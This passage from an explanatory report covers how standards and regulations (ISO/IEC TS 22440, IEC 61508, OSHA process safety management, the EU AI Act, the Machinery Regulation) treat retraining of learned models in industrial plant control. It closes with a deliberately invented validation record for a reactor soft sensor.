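The international committees for AI and for functional safety are now turning this material into requirements. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, they are jointly writing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in several parts. Part 1 will contain the requirements. Companies are to use it together with the functional-safety standards that already apply to them, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Part 3, which gives worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* records.

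The third edition of IEC 61508 is closer to publication. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, according to the entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains the published one.

The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI. The draft that IEC circulated in February 2025 covers class I software, and class II only in combination with TS 22440. For class III, the scope mentions only the hardware on which the software runs. If the final text keeps this wording and appears before TS 22440 does, companies with a class II model will have to combine the new standard with an unfinished specification. According to IEC's list of changes, the software part also adds requirements on regression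 testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change and is needed when a model is retrained.

### Is retraining a change that needs formal review?

Suppose engineers retrain the model of the fouled heat exchanger from earlier sections, and the controller that uses it then runs the hot side 5 K hotter at the same load. The pipes and valves are unchanged. Whether the plant must review this change depends on which rules apply and what the model is allowed to do.

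| Rule | When it applies | When retraining needs review |
|---|---|---|
| US process safety management | The process holds enough of a listed or flammable chemical | Unless the new model counts as a "replacement in kind" |
| IEC 61511 | The model is part of a safety instrumented system | Always |
| EU AI Act | The AI system is high-risk | If the provider did not plan the change and it affects compliance, or if the system's purpose changes |
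| EU Machinery Regulation | The model is part of a machine | If the manufacturer did not plan the change and it adds enough risk to need new protective measures |

#### The US rule

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires management of change under its process safety management standard, 29 CFR 1910.119. The standard covers processes that hold more than a set quantity of a hazardous chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of a flammable gas. It therefore does not cover some factories, power stations and waterworks. The Environmental Protection Agency has a very similar rule for many of the same sites.

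Employers must have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before a change, they must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last, and who must authorise it. They must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts up.

The exception is a replacement in kind, which OSHA defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A new pump of the same type and rating is the usual example. A company could argue that a retrained model is a replacement in kind if it has the same inputs and purpose and its error is within the specified limit.

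The argument is weak for a model that influences control. A pump's specification covers nearly everything about the pump that matters to the process. A neural network's specification might state its error under tested conditions, but the retrained version could behave differently in an emergency that no test included. OSHA's guidance, in a non-mandatory appendix to the standard, lists "computer program revisions" among changes to equipment, alongside changes to alarms and interlocks. The standard dates from 1992 and does not mention learned models, so applying it to retraining is an interpretation, but a company that retrained a controller's model without review would take a considerable legal risk.

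The same appendix lists a change of catalyst. A review of that change should identify the models trained on data from the old catalyst, since they may now be wrong even though nobody has altered them. At Moerdijk, nobody repeated the safety tests after such a change. Management of change can catch drift that follows a deliberate change like this, but not drift caused by fouling in a heat exchanger, which happens without a change request.

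#### The EU AI Act

The main requirements of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" systems. In the text adopted in 2024, these include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries and chemical plants are not listed, but their AI can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine or pressure equipment, that EU law requires an outside body to assess.

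Whether a learned controller is a safety component is debatable. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover a controller that drifts. But a recital, which helps courts interpret the Act, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it and are not necessary for it to function. That description covers a water-pressure monitor but not an optimiser that saves steam. A company that relies on the narrower reading should write down why a failure of its controller would not endanger anyone.

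For a high-risk system, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the system meets the Act's requirements. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. A provider could therefore specify the data, training method, tests and largest permitted change at the start, and later updates within that plan would not need a new assessment. An update that added a new input or extended the model to cover start-up would probably fall outside the plan.

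Under the EU AI Act, a plant that substantially modifies a supplier's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. These include collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after sale, throughout its life. A plant that only uses the system must monitor it according to the instructions and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. That may be too short for slow drift, because engineers may need records from before the drift began. The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. This risk applies to any controller that learns from its own plant data.

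The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the duties on infrastructure systems and 2 August 2027 for those on AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Companies can find the current dates and treatment of machinery in the latest consolidated version of the Act.

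#### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the EU's machinery directive from 20 January 2027. It covers equipment such as compressors and conveyors, so it may apply to a learned model inside a machine even if other laws govern the surrounding chemical process.

The regulation requires an outside body to assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers must set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment, and the machine may not, even while learning, generate settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must also make it possible to correct the machine at all times. Records of safety-related decisions must be kept for a year, and records of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale must be kept for five.

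The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers frozen models. A network that keeps learning in the machine clearly qualifies. A network that engineers trained outside the machine and then froze does not evolve by itself, although its behaviour still came from machine learning. Retraining such a model every month and sending the new version to machines in service falls between these two cases, and a manufacturer that does this should ask the assessing body before treating the model as not self-evolving.

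#### A workable answer

Reviewing every adjustment from scratch would be impractical. A bias correction may change with each laboratory result, and if every change needed five signatures, staff would soon sign without reading. A conventional controller also keeps a running sum of past errors, and nobody reviews each new value because engineers have already approved the formula and its limits.

Plants can use the same principle for models by matching the review to the size of the change:

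- **Adjustment within a fixed limit.** Engineers approve the formula and the maximum correction once. The system logs each change, and reaching the limit triggers an investigation.
- **Retraining with the same inputs, purpose and authority.** Engineers approve the procedure in advance. Each new version must pass every test, and a named engineer signs for it before it affects the plant.
- **A new input, operating range, type of model or level of authority.** The plant carries out a full management-of-change review.

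This arrangement resembles the AI Act's treatment of changes planned in advance. The US rule has no equivalent provision, so a US plant should still record each retrained version as a change and answer OSHA's five points. Most answers can come from the approved procedure. If the model is part of a safety instrumented system, the full IEC 61511 process applies to every version.

Passing the tests is not enough, even if the retrained model is more accurate. In the exchanger example, the reviewer also has to ask whether the equipment can take the extra 5 K, whether the alarms still leave operators enough time to respond, and whether the plant should clean the exchanger instead.

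### An illustrative validation record for one soft sensor

The example record below uses invented numbers, and no regulator or standard prescribes its form. It covers the soft sensor from earlier sections, on the reactor that trips at 180 °C. The plant allows the sensor's estimate to be wrong by 1 °C, so it uses the setpoint of 169 °C.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Reactor temperature estimate, version 3, frozen; stored copy matches the tested file |
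| Use and authority | Feeds the temperature controller, whose setpoint may not exceed 169 °C; no connection to any trip or alarm |
| Operating range | Feed at 60% to 110% of normal, coolant entering at 10 to 30 °C, current catalyst; not valid during start-up or shutdown |
| Acceptance error | On later records kept out of training: average error within 0.2 °C and standard deviation no more than 0.5 °C, separately for summer, winter, low load and high load |
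| Daily check | Compare the estimate with the trip sensor's reading, which the model does not use; if they disagree, use a third thermometer to find out which is wrong |
| Alarm rule | Investigate within one day if a CUSUM chart of the daily differences gives an alarm (k = 0.5, h = 5, s = 0.5 °C) |
| Return to fallback | At once if a daily difference exceeds 1.5 °C, an input fails or the plant leaves the operating range |
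| Fallback test | Switch the model off at low and high load; the conventional controller must keep the real temperature between 165 and 172 °C without help; repeat every six months with each crew |
| Permitted changes | No automatic correction; retraining follows the approved procedure and produces a new record |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if the catalyst, a sensor or the controller's tuning changes |
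| Approver | A process-safety engineer who did not build the model; the operations manager also signs to accept the remaining risk |

The limits are compatible with each other. If the estimate drifted by 0.02 °C a day, the CUSUM chart would give an alarm on about day 28, ignoring random scatter. The error would then be about 0.56 °C, within the 1 °C the plant allows. The two detection rules together would give at most about two false alarms a year, which a small team can investigate.

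A sudden shift is harder to cover. If a fault made the estimate read 1.2 °C low overnight, the daily check might take about three days to reveal it, during which the reactor would run slightly closer to the trip than the plant intended. Hourly checks could shorten the delay, but engineers would have to adjust the chart's settings. The approver has to decide whether three days is acceptable, and the record should give the reason.
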